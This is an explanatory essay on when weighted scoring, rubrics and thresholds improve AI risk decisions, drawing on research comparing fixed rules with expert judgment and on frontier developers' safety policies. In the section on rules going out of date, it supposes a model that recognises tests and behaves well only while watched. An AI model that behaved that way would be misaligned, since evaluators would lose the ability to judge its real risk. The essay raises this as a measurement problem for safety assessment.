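# When weighted scoring improves AI risk decisions and when it disguises judgment

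## What a weighted scoring framework is and how AI risk decisions use one

A weighted scoring framework is a procedure for comparing options that differ in several ways. Users score each option on a list of criteria, multiply each score by a weight for how much that criterion matters, and add up the results. This is the standard method in multicriteria analysis, a family of techniques that governments use to choose between road routes, water projects and suppliers. AI developers, the organisations that rate them and public agencies use weighted scores and similar methods to judge whether an AI system is safe enough to use.

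Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI systems to draft replies to patients' messages. A committee picks three criteria: accuracy of the drafts, strength of safeguards against dangerous advice, and protection of patients' data. It scores both systems on each criterion from 0 (the worst level it expects to see) to 100 (the best), and gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

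| Criterion | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 90 | 60 |
| Safeguards | 0.3 | 40 | 80 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 70 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **71** | **66** |

The total, V, comes from the formula

V = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

where the s terms are the scores and the w terms the weights. For System A that gives (0.5 × 90) + (0.3 × 40) + (0.2 × 70) = 71. The same formula, with slightly different letters, is at the centre of the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024). Anyone who enters the same scores and weights gets the same totals, which makes this a mechanical combination of the evidence. The alternative is holistic judgment: the committee would read the test results, talk them over and pick a system without a fixed rule.

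Because the formula only adds, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, and the weights set how much. With these weights, the committee would accept a loss of five points on safeguards for a gain of three on accuracy, since each is worth 1.5 points of the total. If the committee keeps privacy at 0.2 and shifts weight from accuracy to safeguards, System B wins once the weight on safeguards passes about 0.37, even though neither system has changed.

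The scores also have an arbitrary zero, which somebody chose, so only the differences between them are meaningful. System B's score of 80 doesn't mean its safeguards are twice as good as those of System A, which scored 40.

### Rubrics, weighted sums, matrices and thresholds

People use "risk score" loosely for the output of four different tools. Each tool contains some measurement and some value judgment, and evidence could in principle show only the measurement to be wrong.

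| Tool | What people do with it | Measurement | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Match a system to written descriptions of each score on one criterion | Which description fits | Where one level ends and the next begins |
| Weighted sum | Add scores on several criteria into one total | How the system performs on each criterion | The weights, and what each step in performance is worth |
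| Likelihood-by-impact matrix | Rate how probable a harm is and how bad it would be, then multiply the ratings or look them up in a grid | The probability and size of the harm | How bad each harm counts as, and which results call for action |
| Threshold | Take a required action once one measure reaches a set level | Whether the system has reached it | Where the level sits, and what action follows |

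METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a rubric from Microsoft's release policy. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model rates "low" if it gives out nothing beyond public information and "medium" if it gives an existing expert some help with a known threat. It rates "critical" if it gives an expert meaningful help towards a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one significantly easier for someone with little skill. Testers can investigate which description fits a model, but how much help counts as "meaningful" depends partly on how much risk Microsoft will accept, which testing can't determine.

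Scores in a weighted sum hide a similar mixture of measurement and preference. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of an emergency call system. Raising its capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points to its score, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The points express a preference about the measured capacity. In the guide, subject experts therefore judge how each option performs, and the people with a stake in the decision say what that performance is worth to them. When the same people rate an option directly, without a scale of performance, the score doesn't separate the two judgments. The hospital's score of 40 for safeguards has this fault because the committee never said how many dangerous replies got through.

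The matrix has no weights, but multiplying its ratings still involves a value judgment. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes the matrix as the typical form of AI risk evaluation in organisations, usually with ratings from 1 to 5. On those scales, a nuisance that happens constantly (likelihood 5 × severity 2 = 10) outranks a catastrophe that will probably never happen (likelihood 1 × severity 5 = 5). An organisation might want that ranking, but multiplying the ratings produces it whether or not anyone has argued for it.

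With a threshold, a high score on one criterion cannot make up for a score below the minimum on another. If the hospital requires at least 50 for safeguards, System A fails, even with its 90 for accuracy. The value judgment now lies in choosing the minimum. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most capable models, covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer, but starting the policy at thousands of casualties rather than hundreds is a value judgment.

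Risk managers have long handled these two kinds of question in separate stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual sequence, in which risk analysis estimates how likely and how serious a harm is, and risk evaluation then decides whether that risk is acceptable. The criteria for what counts as acceptable belong to the planning stage, which comes before both.

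### Where AI decisions use each tool

The companies that build the most capable AI models mainly use thresholds and discretion to decide whether to release a model. They publish their rules in frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks. METR compared twelve of these frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine set capability thresholds. Regulators have also pushed for thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain the thresholds they use.

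None of the three largest developers treats a threshold as a purely mechanical test. OpenAI sets performance levels on automated tests in advance, but its finding that a model has crossed a threshold also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI applied this policy in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on test results and expert assessments together, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on 1 September, making Astra the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI was revising its safety rules at the time, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

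The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets capability thresholds that call for "a strong argument" that a given catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic also commits to explaining whether its models' benefits justify their risks, but it doesn't assign weights to either. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that end in an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI has since moved further from adding up scores. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is under control.

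Outside organisations use weighted totals to rate AI companies' safety policies, and Canada's federal government uses a points questionnaire to grade automated systems. Corporate risk registers, which list what might go wrong, rely more on likelihood-by-impact ratings, though some proposals, such as Murphy and Matthews's 64-factor framework, would build those ratings from smaller scored items. An argument about badly chosen weights therefore applies directly to a company's safety grade but hardly at all to the release of Astra, where people had to judge what the evidence showed overall.

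### Four meanings of "better"

Someone who claims that scoring improves decisions may mean any of four things. The scores may be more accurate, or closer to the truth. They may be less noisy, so that a system's score depends less on who assesses it. They may be less biased, meaning they have less error in one consistent direction, such as when every assessor scores a familiar supplier too generously. Or it may be easier to hold people accountable for the decision, because an outsider can trace it to specific evidence and people.

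Accuracy depends on both bias and noise, because the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the scores, which measures the noise. Suppose a year of use would show that System B's safeguards deserved a 60. Three assessors working without a rubric give them 45, 60 and 75. These scores average 60, so there is no bias, and the average squared error of 150 is entirely noise.

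The hospital then writes a rubric that awards points for written safety policies, of which this supplier has many. The same assessors now give scores of 78, 80 and 82. The noise has almost gone, but the bias is 20 points and the average squared error has risen to about 403. The assessors agree more closely but are further from the truth, so their agreement here is not a sign of quality. Accountability may still have improved, because an outsider who reads the rubric can see that it rewards paperwork, which they could not have learned from the earlier scores of 45, 60 and 75.

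A decision method can also give up explanation to gain accuracy. For example, a statistical model with hundreds of inputs might predict incidents better than any committee but give an injured patient no reasons to examine.

The UK government's main guidance on analysis has a list of requirements, reproduced by the Government Analysis Function, in which "repeatable", "objective" and "grounded in reality" are separate entries. Claims about AI scoring tools need the same separation, because a tool could well make assessors more consistent without improving safety. Murphy and Matthews expect their factors to reduce bias, make assessors more consistent and create clearer accountability, but they acknowledge that the effect on real outcomes, such as fewer incidents, still needs testing.

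Weights can't really be accurate or inaccurate in the way scores can, because no later event could show that privacy deserved a weight of 0.2. The Government Analysis Function treats the result as the choice a decision maker should make to be consistent with preferences already stated, so a weight should be judged by whether it expresses the preferences of the people entitled to set it. Weights can still be noisy, because people asked directly how strongly they prefer one thing to another tend to give different answers when asked again, although the order in which they rank things is fairly stable.

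### Judgment laundering

Judgment laundering means presenting a discretionary choice as the output of a neutral procedure. The charge is easy to make and hard to answer, so it needs criteria that someone can check. It holds when both the result depended on a choice that the decision makers could reasonably have made differently, and their account of the decision attributes the result to the procedure without disclosing that choice.

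A sensitivity analysis tests the first condition by recalculating the result under other reasonable weights or scores. If System A wins under every set of weights that a sensible committee might defend, the choice of weights did not affect the result. The analysis should also vary the list of criteria, because a committee can fix a result by leaving one out. The second condition is met if someone who has only the official account can tell that there was a choice, who made it and why.

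Suppose the hospital's committee had first set the weights at 0.3 for accuracy and 0.5 for safeguards, and System B had won by 70 to 61. The medical director, who prefers System A, swaps the two weights. The paper sent to the board then reports that System A "scored highest, by 71 to 66". This case meets both conditions. Precommitment, which means fixing criteria, weights and thresholds before seeing how the options score, would have prevented the swap, though it would not have made the original weights neutral.

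Both conditions depend on what decided the result and what the board could find out about it, not on the director's intent. The director may sincerely believe that accuracy always mattered most and that the first weights were a mistake.

Subjective scoring is not laundering when the committee discloses it. If System A gets a 40 for safeguards based on two members' impressions, and the committee records that, readers can judge how far to trust the number. A calculation error is not laundering either, because nobody chose the result. If a spreadsheet picks up last year's weights, the committee can correct it. An override, a decision that departs from what the score or threshold prescribes, can also be honest. The director could have left the weights alone and written that System B scored higher but that the hospital should take System A because System B's supplier could not start until spring.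 The board could then have considered that reason and, if it disagreed, rejected it.

By this test, developers' release policies are, on paper, mostly open about their use of discretion. OpenAI states that it uses holistic judgment when determining whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A developer that relied on such an assessment and announced only that the model had passed its tests would be disguising a judgment, even without using a weighted sum.

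## When fixed rules beat expert judgment

Anthropic admitted that its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was more subjective than it would have liked, but that doesn't show whether a fixed rule would have done better. Psychologists have compared rules with experts for about a century, mostly on predictions about people, such as who will break parole or do well in a job. Rules usually do at least as well as experts and often do better. This is strong evidence for using scores, but the rules' advantage depends on conditions that only some AI decisions meet.

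### Collecting information and combining it

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared the accuracy of two ways to predict one of a few possible outcomes from a fixed set of facts about a person: an expert weighs the facts in their head, or a formula combines them. He had about 20 studies to go on. Grove and Meehl reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the formula did as well as the experts or better in every one.

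In the oldest example, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every factor in his favour and added up the points, so this was a weighted scoring framework with equal weights. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

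Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Their predictions of failure were correct 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for Burgess's tally. For all three, predictions of success were correct 80 to 86% of the time. The tally was about as accurate as the better psychiatrist, but it produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided.

Meehl separated collecting information from combining it, and asked only about the second. A formula can include an expert's impressions among its inputs. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, and some were pure interpretation, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman set the weights by judgment, drawing on earlier studies.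 For the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right 90% of the time and the psychiatric staff 52%. For the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

A study of Hodgkin's disease shows even more clearly that noticing the relevant features and combining them are separate skills. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded what they saw and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. The formula had the advantage of being fitted to the survival data, but it could not have worked unless the doctors had noticed the relevant features.

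The same division applies to an AI evaluation. A red-teamer, someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, may get the impression that its safeguards are brittle and turn that impression into a rating. Meehl's evidence is compatible with this step. It counts against the next one, in which a committee reads all the ratings and forms an overall view without a rule.

Meehl called a mechanical rule actuarial if it was based on how often things had happened in the past. The hospital committee's formula for choosing between two AI systems was mechanical but not actuarial, because the members picked the weights without a record of how earlier systems had turned out. Evidence that actuarial rules beat experts therefore doesn't automatically support a formula like theirs.

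### How large the advantage is

The largest review of the evidence, which Grove and Meehl summarise, covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour published in English since the 1920s. The people making predictions ranged from the untrained to medical specialists, and the rules ranged from a single cut-off to elaborate statistical models. The reviewers accepted a study only if the people and the rule predicted the same cases, and either both had the same information or one had all of the other's information and more. They also excluded comparisons in which people could skip the hard cases but the rule had to predict every case.

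The reviewers called a study a tie unless one method beat the other by at least roughly the difference between 50% and 60% correct. Rules did better in 64 studies, experts did better in eight, and the other 64 were ties. In the full report, published in 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average and had a substantial advantage in 33 to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. The eight studies that favored experts had no obvious feature in common, so the reviewers could not identify a field where experts reliably do better. More experienced experts did no better against the rules than novices.

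Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006) reached a similar result in a review of 56 years of research on clinical judgment. Recht reports that statistical methods did better in 52% of the review's 48 comparisons, experts did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

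*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) gathers 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. In each sample, experts and a rule used closely matched information to predict the same outcome. The paper measures accuracy as the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they lined up perfectly with what happened.

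| Outcome | Rule | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic measures | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The rule's correlation with job performance is more than 50% higher than the experts'. The experts in these studies knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the rule used. Yet the rule's correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in performance.

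The last row, which covers faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and completion of degrees, is close to a tie, though the expert figure rests on only 161 students. Experts did better than the rule in only one of the 25 samples, where faculty ratings of 38 students had a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the rule. The averages also depend on how strongly one corrects for the formulas' weights having been fitted to past data. Under the strictest correction, the rule lost its advantage on two of the five outcomes, but experts still did no better than the rule.

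Ties are therefore common: 47% of the studies in the largest review and 38% of the comparisons in the 2006 review. Grove and Meehl think a tie should count in favour of the rule, because rules are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. This is a good argument for a hospital with hundreds of similar patients, but a poor one for a developer that releases a few major models a year, because the cost of a meeting is trivial compared with the harm a mistake could do. When the methods tie on accuracy, the developer has to choose between them on other qualities, such as consistency and accountability.

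### Why crude weights can beat experts

Finding the best weights takes data on past outcomes, which people designing a scoring framework often lack. Dawes tested how well a rule would do with weights that nobody had optimised. For psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, he put test scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The totals correlated 0.48 with professors' later ratings of the students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 of the 111 students.

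He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, then tried weights of random size. They fixed only the direction of each factor, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour, and drew new weights 10,000 times for each of five prediction tasks. In the table, "model of the judges" means a formula that imitates people's past judgments, and "fitted weights" are weights calculated from one set of outcomes and tested on another.

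| Task | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling neurosis from psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

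On average, random weights beat the judges in four tasks and tied in the fifth, and equal weights beat the judges in all five. Equal weights also beat fitted weights in three of the four tasks where Dawes could compare the two. Fitted weights reflect chance patterns in the sample used to fit them, and Dawes reports that they need 15 or 20 observations per factor before they do better than equal weights on new cases.

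The "model of the judges" helps explain why people predict so badly. A researcher finds the weights that best reproduce an expert's past judgments, then applies them to every case. The model has no information that the expert lacked, yet it usually predicts better. In one study it outperformed 26 of 29 clinical psychologists, and in the Illinois study it outperformed every judge.

Experts lose accuracy because they don't apply their own policy consistently. They may give an interview great weight for one applicant and little for the next. Kuncel and colleagues point out that these inconsistencies could reflect real insight, but earlier research found that experts' judgments contained almost no predictive information beyond what a simple weighted sum captured. The inconsistencies are therefore mostly noise, which a fixed rule avoids.

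Comparing the model's weights with random ones tests whether consistency explains its success. If the model had succeeded by capturing an expert's judgment of what matters most, its weights should have clearly outperformed random ones. They beat random weights in only two of the five tasks, by 0.01 and 0.05. Most of the gain seems to come from choosing relevant factors, knowing whether each one counts for or against a case, and adding them up the same way every time. The sizes of the weights matter much less, because totals built from different positive weights tend to rank cases alike when the factors aren't negatively correlated.

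Dawes knew of one published exception. In 1976 Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. The officers averaged 74% correct, and models of their judgments averaged 72%. When Lewis Goldberg rescaled the skewed ratios before building the models, 72% of the models did better than the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was 80% correct, better than the average officer or model.

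Rescaling matters for any scoring framework. In Dawes's admissions example, viable applicants' test scores range from 500 to 800 and their grades from 3.0 to 4.0. Adding the raw numbers would make the ranking depend almost entirely on test scores, even though each weight is nominally 1.

Dawes also recommended equal weights for choices with no single outcome to predict, such as which bullet the Denver police should carry. In 1974 the police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what they cared about and had ballistics experts score the bullets on those criteria. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped attackers more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to cause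 serious injury, and the city adopted it.

That was a sensible way to settle a dispute. But the weights expressed preferences, as the hospital's did, so it is not evidence that equal weights are accurate. The new bullet improved on the old one in both respects, which made it attractive and made the exact weights less important. An AI developer choosing between a more useful model and a safer one may not have an option that improves both usefulness and safety.

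### Rare facts, missing information and stale rules

The best-known objection to fixed rules comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then we learn that he is in a hip cast with a broken leg. Anyone would ignore the formula. Each fact like this may be too rare to include in a formula, but together such facts may be common enough to matter. On this view, experts should be free to overrule the formula when they notice one.

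Grove and Meehl make an arithmetic argument about cases where experts and rules disagree. Suppose an expert and a rule agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Any difference in their accuracy must come from the other 20, where one is right and the other is wrong. If the expert is less accurate overall, the expert must have been wrong in more than half of those 20. Since experts seldom outperform rules, they can't be right in most of their disagreements with rules.

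Grove and Meehl acknowledge that this doesn't show every override is a mistake. For example, four of the 20 cases might involve real broken legs, and the expert might get them all right. In the other 16, the expert might weigh ordinary facts inconsistently and get 12 wrong. The expert would then be right in eight of the 20 cases and the rule in 12, while someone who followed the rule except for the broken legs would be right in 16. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend overriding a rule only when the reasons for doing so are very strong, although in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested how well such overrides work.

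A broken leg meets a high standard for overriding a fixed rule because the fact is easy to confirm and its effect is close to certain. If AI evaluators find that a software fault recorded every failed safety test as a pass, they should discard the score. A senior engineer's sense that this model is different from the last one doesn't meet that standard.

Most of the 136 studies gave experts all the information that went into the rule and more, despite experts' further complaint that such studies deny them the information they normally use. The rule never had more information than the experts. In 1943, for example, Sarbin compared counsellors' predictions of students' college grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of these, several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They did as well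 as the formula for women and worse for men.

The objection is stronger where experts decide what to investigate next. An evaluator who sees an odd result can design another test right away, and may learn more from it than from reweighting the first results. Meehl's question applies only after the evidence has been gathered.

Rules can also go out of date. Recht notes that statistical predictions often lose accuracy quickly as the population changes. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades after they stop working well. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main dimensions of jobs have changed little over time. They add that a weighted sum keeps most of its predictive power unless a factor starts to predict the opposite of what it did before, which they say researchers have never observed in hiring. If circumstances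 did change, they argue, experts should change the rule's weights rather than go back to judging each case in their heads. Grove and Meehl add that an expert's private formula can go out of date too.

Their reply is convincing about hiring managers but less so about AI, because the system being assessed can change a great deal from one model to the next. A low rate of dangerous answers in testing is reassuring if a model can't recognise a test. If a later model can, and behaves well only while testers are watching, the same low rate means very little. Changing the weights would not fix this, because the measurement would no longer track the risk.

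### Which AI decisions meet the conditions

Recht argues that rules win almost by definition once everyone has agreed on how to keep score. Sort cases into groups that look identical in the available data, and suppose that a fraction q of one group turns out badly. A forecaster gives everyone in that group the same probability, p. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a bad outcome as 1 and a good one as 0. The average penalty for the group is

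q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. The best forecast is therefore the group's actual rate of bad outcomes.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 accounts with a certain pattern of use are running scams. A rule that forecasts 0.2 for each of them has an average squared error of 0.16. A reviewer who forecasts 0.1 for half the accounts and 0.3 for the rest, without being able to tell them apart, has an average squared error of 0.17. The extra 0.01 comes entirely from the noise in the reviewer's forecasts and equals their variance. A reviewer who could tell the accounts apart might do better than 0.16, but once they had described what they were looking for, it could be added to the rule.

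Recht's argument requires a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a comparison based only on average performance. It also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, since otherwise nobody can estimate q. AI decisions vary widely in how well they meet each requirement.

Fixed rules suit questions with only a few possible outcomes. Screening for misuse fits well, because an account either is or isn't running a scam. So does testing a safeguard, because an attack either gets through or doesn't. A decision to release a powerful model can be put in the same form. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm by numbers of casualties and economic losses. But someone still has to think of the ways the model could cause such harm, and Meehl considered expert judgment indispensable for open-ended questions like this.

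**Machine-readable data** is the easiest condition for AI developers to meet. They have usage logs and test results, and language models can now turn written reports into data, as Recht observes of health records. Experts can record their impressions as ratings. But for a new kind of catastrophe, a developer may have plenty of data and not know which of it matters.

**Evaluation on average.** A company that screens millions of conversations can reasonably judge its method by the total harm from missed scams and false alarms. Recht's argument holds for any penalties chosen in advance, even if a missed attack counts as a thousand times worse than a false alarm, so the severity of a catastrophe is not in itself a reason to reject a rule.

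Unprecedented catastrophes leave no record to average. If every release carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, a developer would have about an 8% chance of getting through 50 releases without one. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per release was below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, all with similar risks.

Grove and Meehl answer the objection that statistics are irrelevant to a one-off decision. They imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one holding a single bullet and the other five. The prisoner should obviously choose the gun with one bullet, so probabilities matter even for a single event. Unlike the prisoner, though, a developer facing a new kind of catastrophe does not know the odds.

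**The future must resemble the past.** Scam detection meets this condition until the scammers adapt, and then the company can retrain its rule on fresh cases. A new model with new abilities may have no suitable past cases. Even where outcomes exist, there may be too few. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per factor before they can be expected to beat equal weights. For the 64 factors in Murphy and Matthews's framework, that is roughly 960 to 1,280 assessments with known outcomes.

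Safeguard failures fall between scams and catastrophes. A developer can record what its experts and a rule each predict for hundreds of versions and configurations of a safeguard, have its red team attack them, and count which was right more often. Grove and Meehl recommend much the same to sceptical clinics, and say it takes little more than someone to tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases. The developer's test would provide direct evidence about AI, which the three reviews don't provide because they cover predictions about health, human behaviour, work and study.

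Such a tally can mislead if the prediction affects the outcome or where people look for it. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it carelessly and gets the small tip he predicted. In AI, a prediction can instead help prevent the outcome. If experts call a model dangerous and the developer adds strong safeguards, a year without incidents doesn't show that the experts were wrong. A company that investigates only the accounts its rule flags for misuse won't discover the scams the rule missed. It can correct for this by also checking a random sample of the accounts the rule didn't flag.

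The best argument for using a scoring rule for catastrophes comes from Dawes, who considered outcomes that nobody can measure. His example was a graduate student's eventual professional fulfilment, which would take at least 20 years to assess even if someone could define it. He suggested that if we know which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the outcome, we should add them up with simple weights rather than rely on intuition. AI developers arguably know that much, since other things being equal, greater ability to help with weapons raises the risk and stronger safeguards lower it.

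The factors may interact, since weak safeguards matter more when a model is more capable, but interaction alone does not necessarily make a simple sum inaccurate. In the ellipse experiment in Dawes's table, the true values came from multiplying the dimensions in pairs and adding the products, yet simply adding the dimensions gave scores that had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

But a correlation shows how well a rule orders cases, not whether its scores are at the right level. Adding 20 points to every model's score would leave the correlation unchanged. Dawes defended the measure by arguing that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, such as the strongest applicants for a fixed number of places. Correlation therefore suits the hospital, which has to pick one of two systems. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has to know whether its risk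 is below an acceptable level, and a rule could rank ten models correctly even if none is safe enough.

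## Writing criteria and scoring against them

A fixed rule can only combine the scores it is given, so better weights can't correct a score like the 40 that the hospital's committee gave System A for safeguards. To produce a useful score, the committee has to turn a vague worry about dangerous advice into a criterion, describe what earns each score, gather evidence, have several people score it separately, and compare their scores. Bias and noise can enter at each step.

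### Choosing criteria and describing the levels

A criterion that measures a convenient stand-in can bias every score, as happened when the hospital's rubric gave points for written safety policies. Careful scoring can't remove that bias, because every assessor applies the same faulty criterion.

Even a criterion that looks objective can have this fault. Universities often judge researchers by the H-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech point out in *Productivity metrics and hiring rubrics are warped by cultural schemas of merit* (2023) that the index counts self-citations, which men make much more often than women do. It also makes no allowance for years without publications, such as those after family leave.

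The committee has to describe each level of a criterion. If the scale runs only from "weak" to "strong", each assessor decides what "strong" means, which creates noise. An assessor may also expect more from an unfamiliar supplier than from a familiar one, which creates bias. A rubric could instead award 100 points for no dangerous replies to 500 test messages, 70 for one or two, 40 for three to ten and 0 for more than ten. It would also have to define "dangerous", perhaps as advice that a doctor would expect to harm a patient who followed it.

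In *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Education Next, 2021), the education researcher David Quinn tested whether describing each scoring level reduces racial bias. He asked 1,549 American teachers to grade a short account of a weekend, apparently written by a boy in second grade. A random half read a version in which the boy called his brother Dashawn, which suggested a Black author. The rest read a version with the name Connor, which suggested a white author. The texts were otherwise identical, so any real difference in grades between the groups was bias, and Quinn could measure it without knowing what grade the work deserved.

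Teachers first rated a piece of writing on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of the levels. About 35% rated it at grade level or above when the writer was Connor's brother, compared with about 30% when he was Dashawn's, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. They then graded the text again with a four-point rubric that described how well the writer recounted an event, and about 37% of each group gave one of the top two ratings.

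The randomly assigned names make the first result convincing, but the comparison between the two scales is weaker. Every teacher graded the text on the vague scale first and then with the rubric. The rubric also had fewer points and covered a single skill, while the vague scale left teachers free to consider spelling, grammar or anything else. Quinn therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the descriptions. AI evaluators could adapt this design by giving assessors the same test results under different developers' names and randomising which scale each assessor uses.

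### When a rule reduces bias but not mistakes

A larger experiment measured bias and accuracy separately. *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 short exercises, submitted by researchers from around the world, that were meant to stop people favouring good-looking applicants. More than 20,000 people took part over four rounds, each judging 64 applicants to an imaginary honour society and accepting about half. Each application contained two grade averages, an interview score, a rating for recommendation letters and a photograph. The organisers gave half the applicants slightly better qualifications overall, so every decision was either right or wrong.

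The researchers measured bias by comparing how well qualified attractive and less attractive applicants had to seem before participants said yes. A gap of 0 in the table means participants held both groups to the same standard, and a positive gap means they were more lenient towards attractive applicants. The figures come from the second round, which retested the more promising exercises.

| What participants did first | Correct decisions | Gap in standards |
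|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the standard instructions | 67.8% | 0.12 |
| Learned to accept anyone who met two of three cut-offs | 80.3% | 0.02 |
| Learned the average qualifications and to accept anyone above average overall | 73.7% | 0.01 |
| Practised on 32 applications, with feedback | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Estimated the averages and wrote their own rule | 67.4% | 0.04 |
| Wrote their own rule using one qualification | 65.0% | 0.06 |
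| Learned a rule with exceptions for near misses | 64.5% | 0.00 |

Only four of the 30 exercises, the first four after the control group in the table, worked well enough to reach the last two rounds. The two simple rules that researchers supplied worked best, and they also worked for people with hiring experience. None of the seven exercises that warned participants about bias had a reliable effect. Neither did telling them they would have to justify a decision afterwards. In one exercise, participants read about orchestras that hold auditions behind screens and were invited to cover the photographs with a hand. Covering them would have removed the bias completely, but participants' decisions were no fairer.

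Participants given the rule in the last row did worse than people with no rule at all, which should caution anyone who writes a rubric. The rule set cut-offs for science grades and interview scores, but also let participants accept someone "reasonably close" to the cut-offs who had good humanities grades. On one sensible reading of "reasonably close", the rule would have been right about 70% of the time. Participants did worse either because the rule was too complicated or because they read the phrase in different ways.

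Participants' own rules would often have performed poorly even if followed perfectly. One participant's rule, to accept only applicants with interview scores above 85, would have been right 62.5% of the time. Writing a rule after estimating the averages made participants less biased, but they made about as many mistakes as before. The mistakes were just spread more evenly between attractive and less attractive applicants.

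This limits what the contest can show about AI risk. The researchers who supplied the best rules had access to the applications and knew how the organisers had defined a qualified applicant. People writing a rubric for catastrophic risk have no comparable knowledge of the right answers. They are more like the participants who wrote their own rules, so they might reasonably hope for less favouritism but shouldn't assume that their scores will be more accurate.

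### Gathering evidence and scoring it separately

The hospital should send the same test messages to both systems. If one assessor tests System A with questions about drug doses and another tests System B with questions about appointment times, the scores may differ because of the questions. Letting each supplier choose its own messages would be worse, because both would choose messages their systems handle well.

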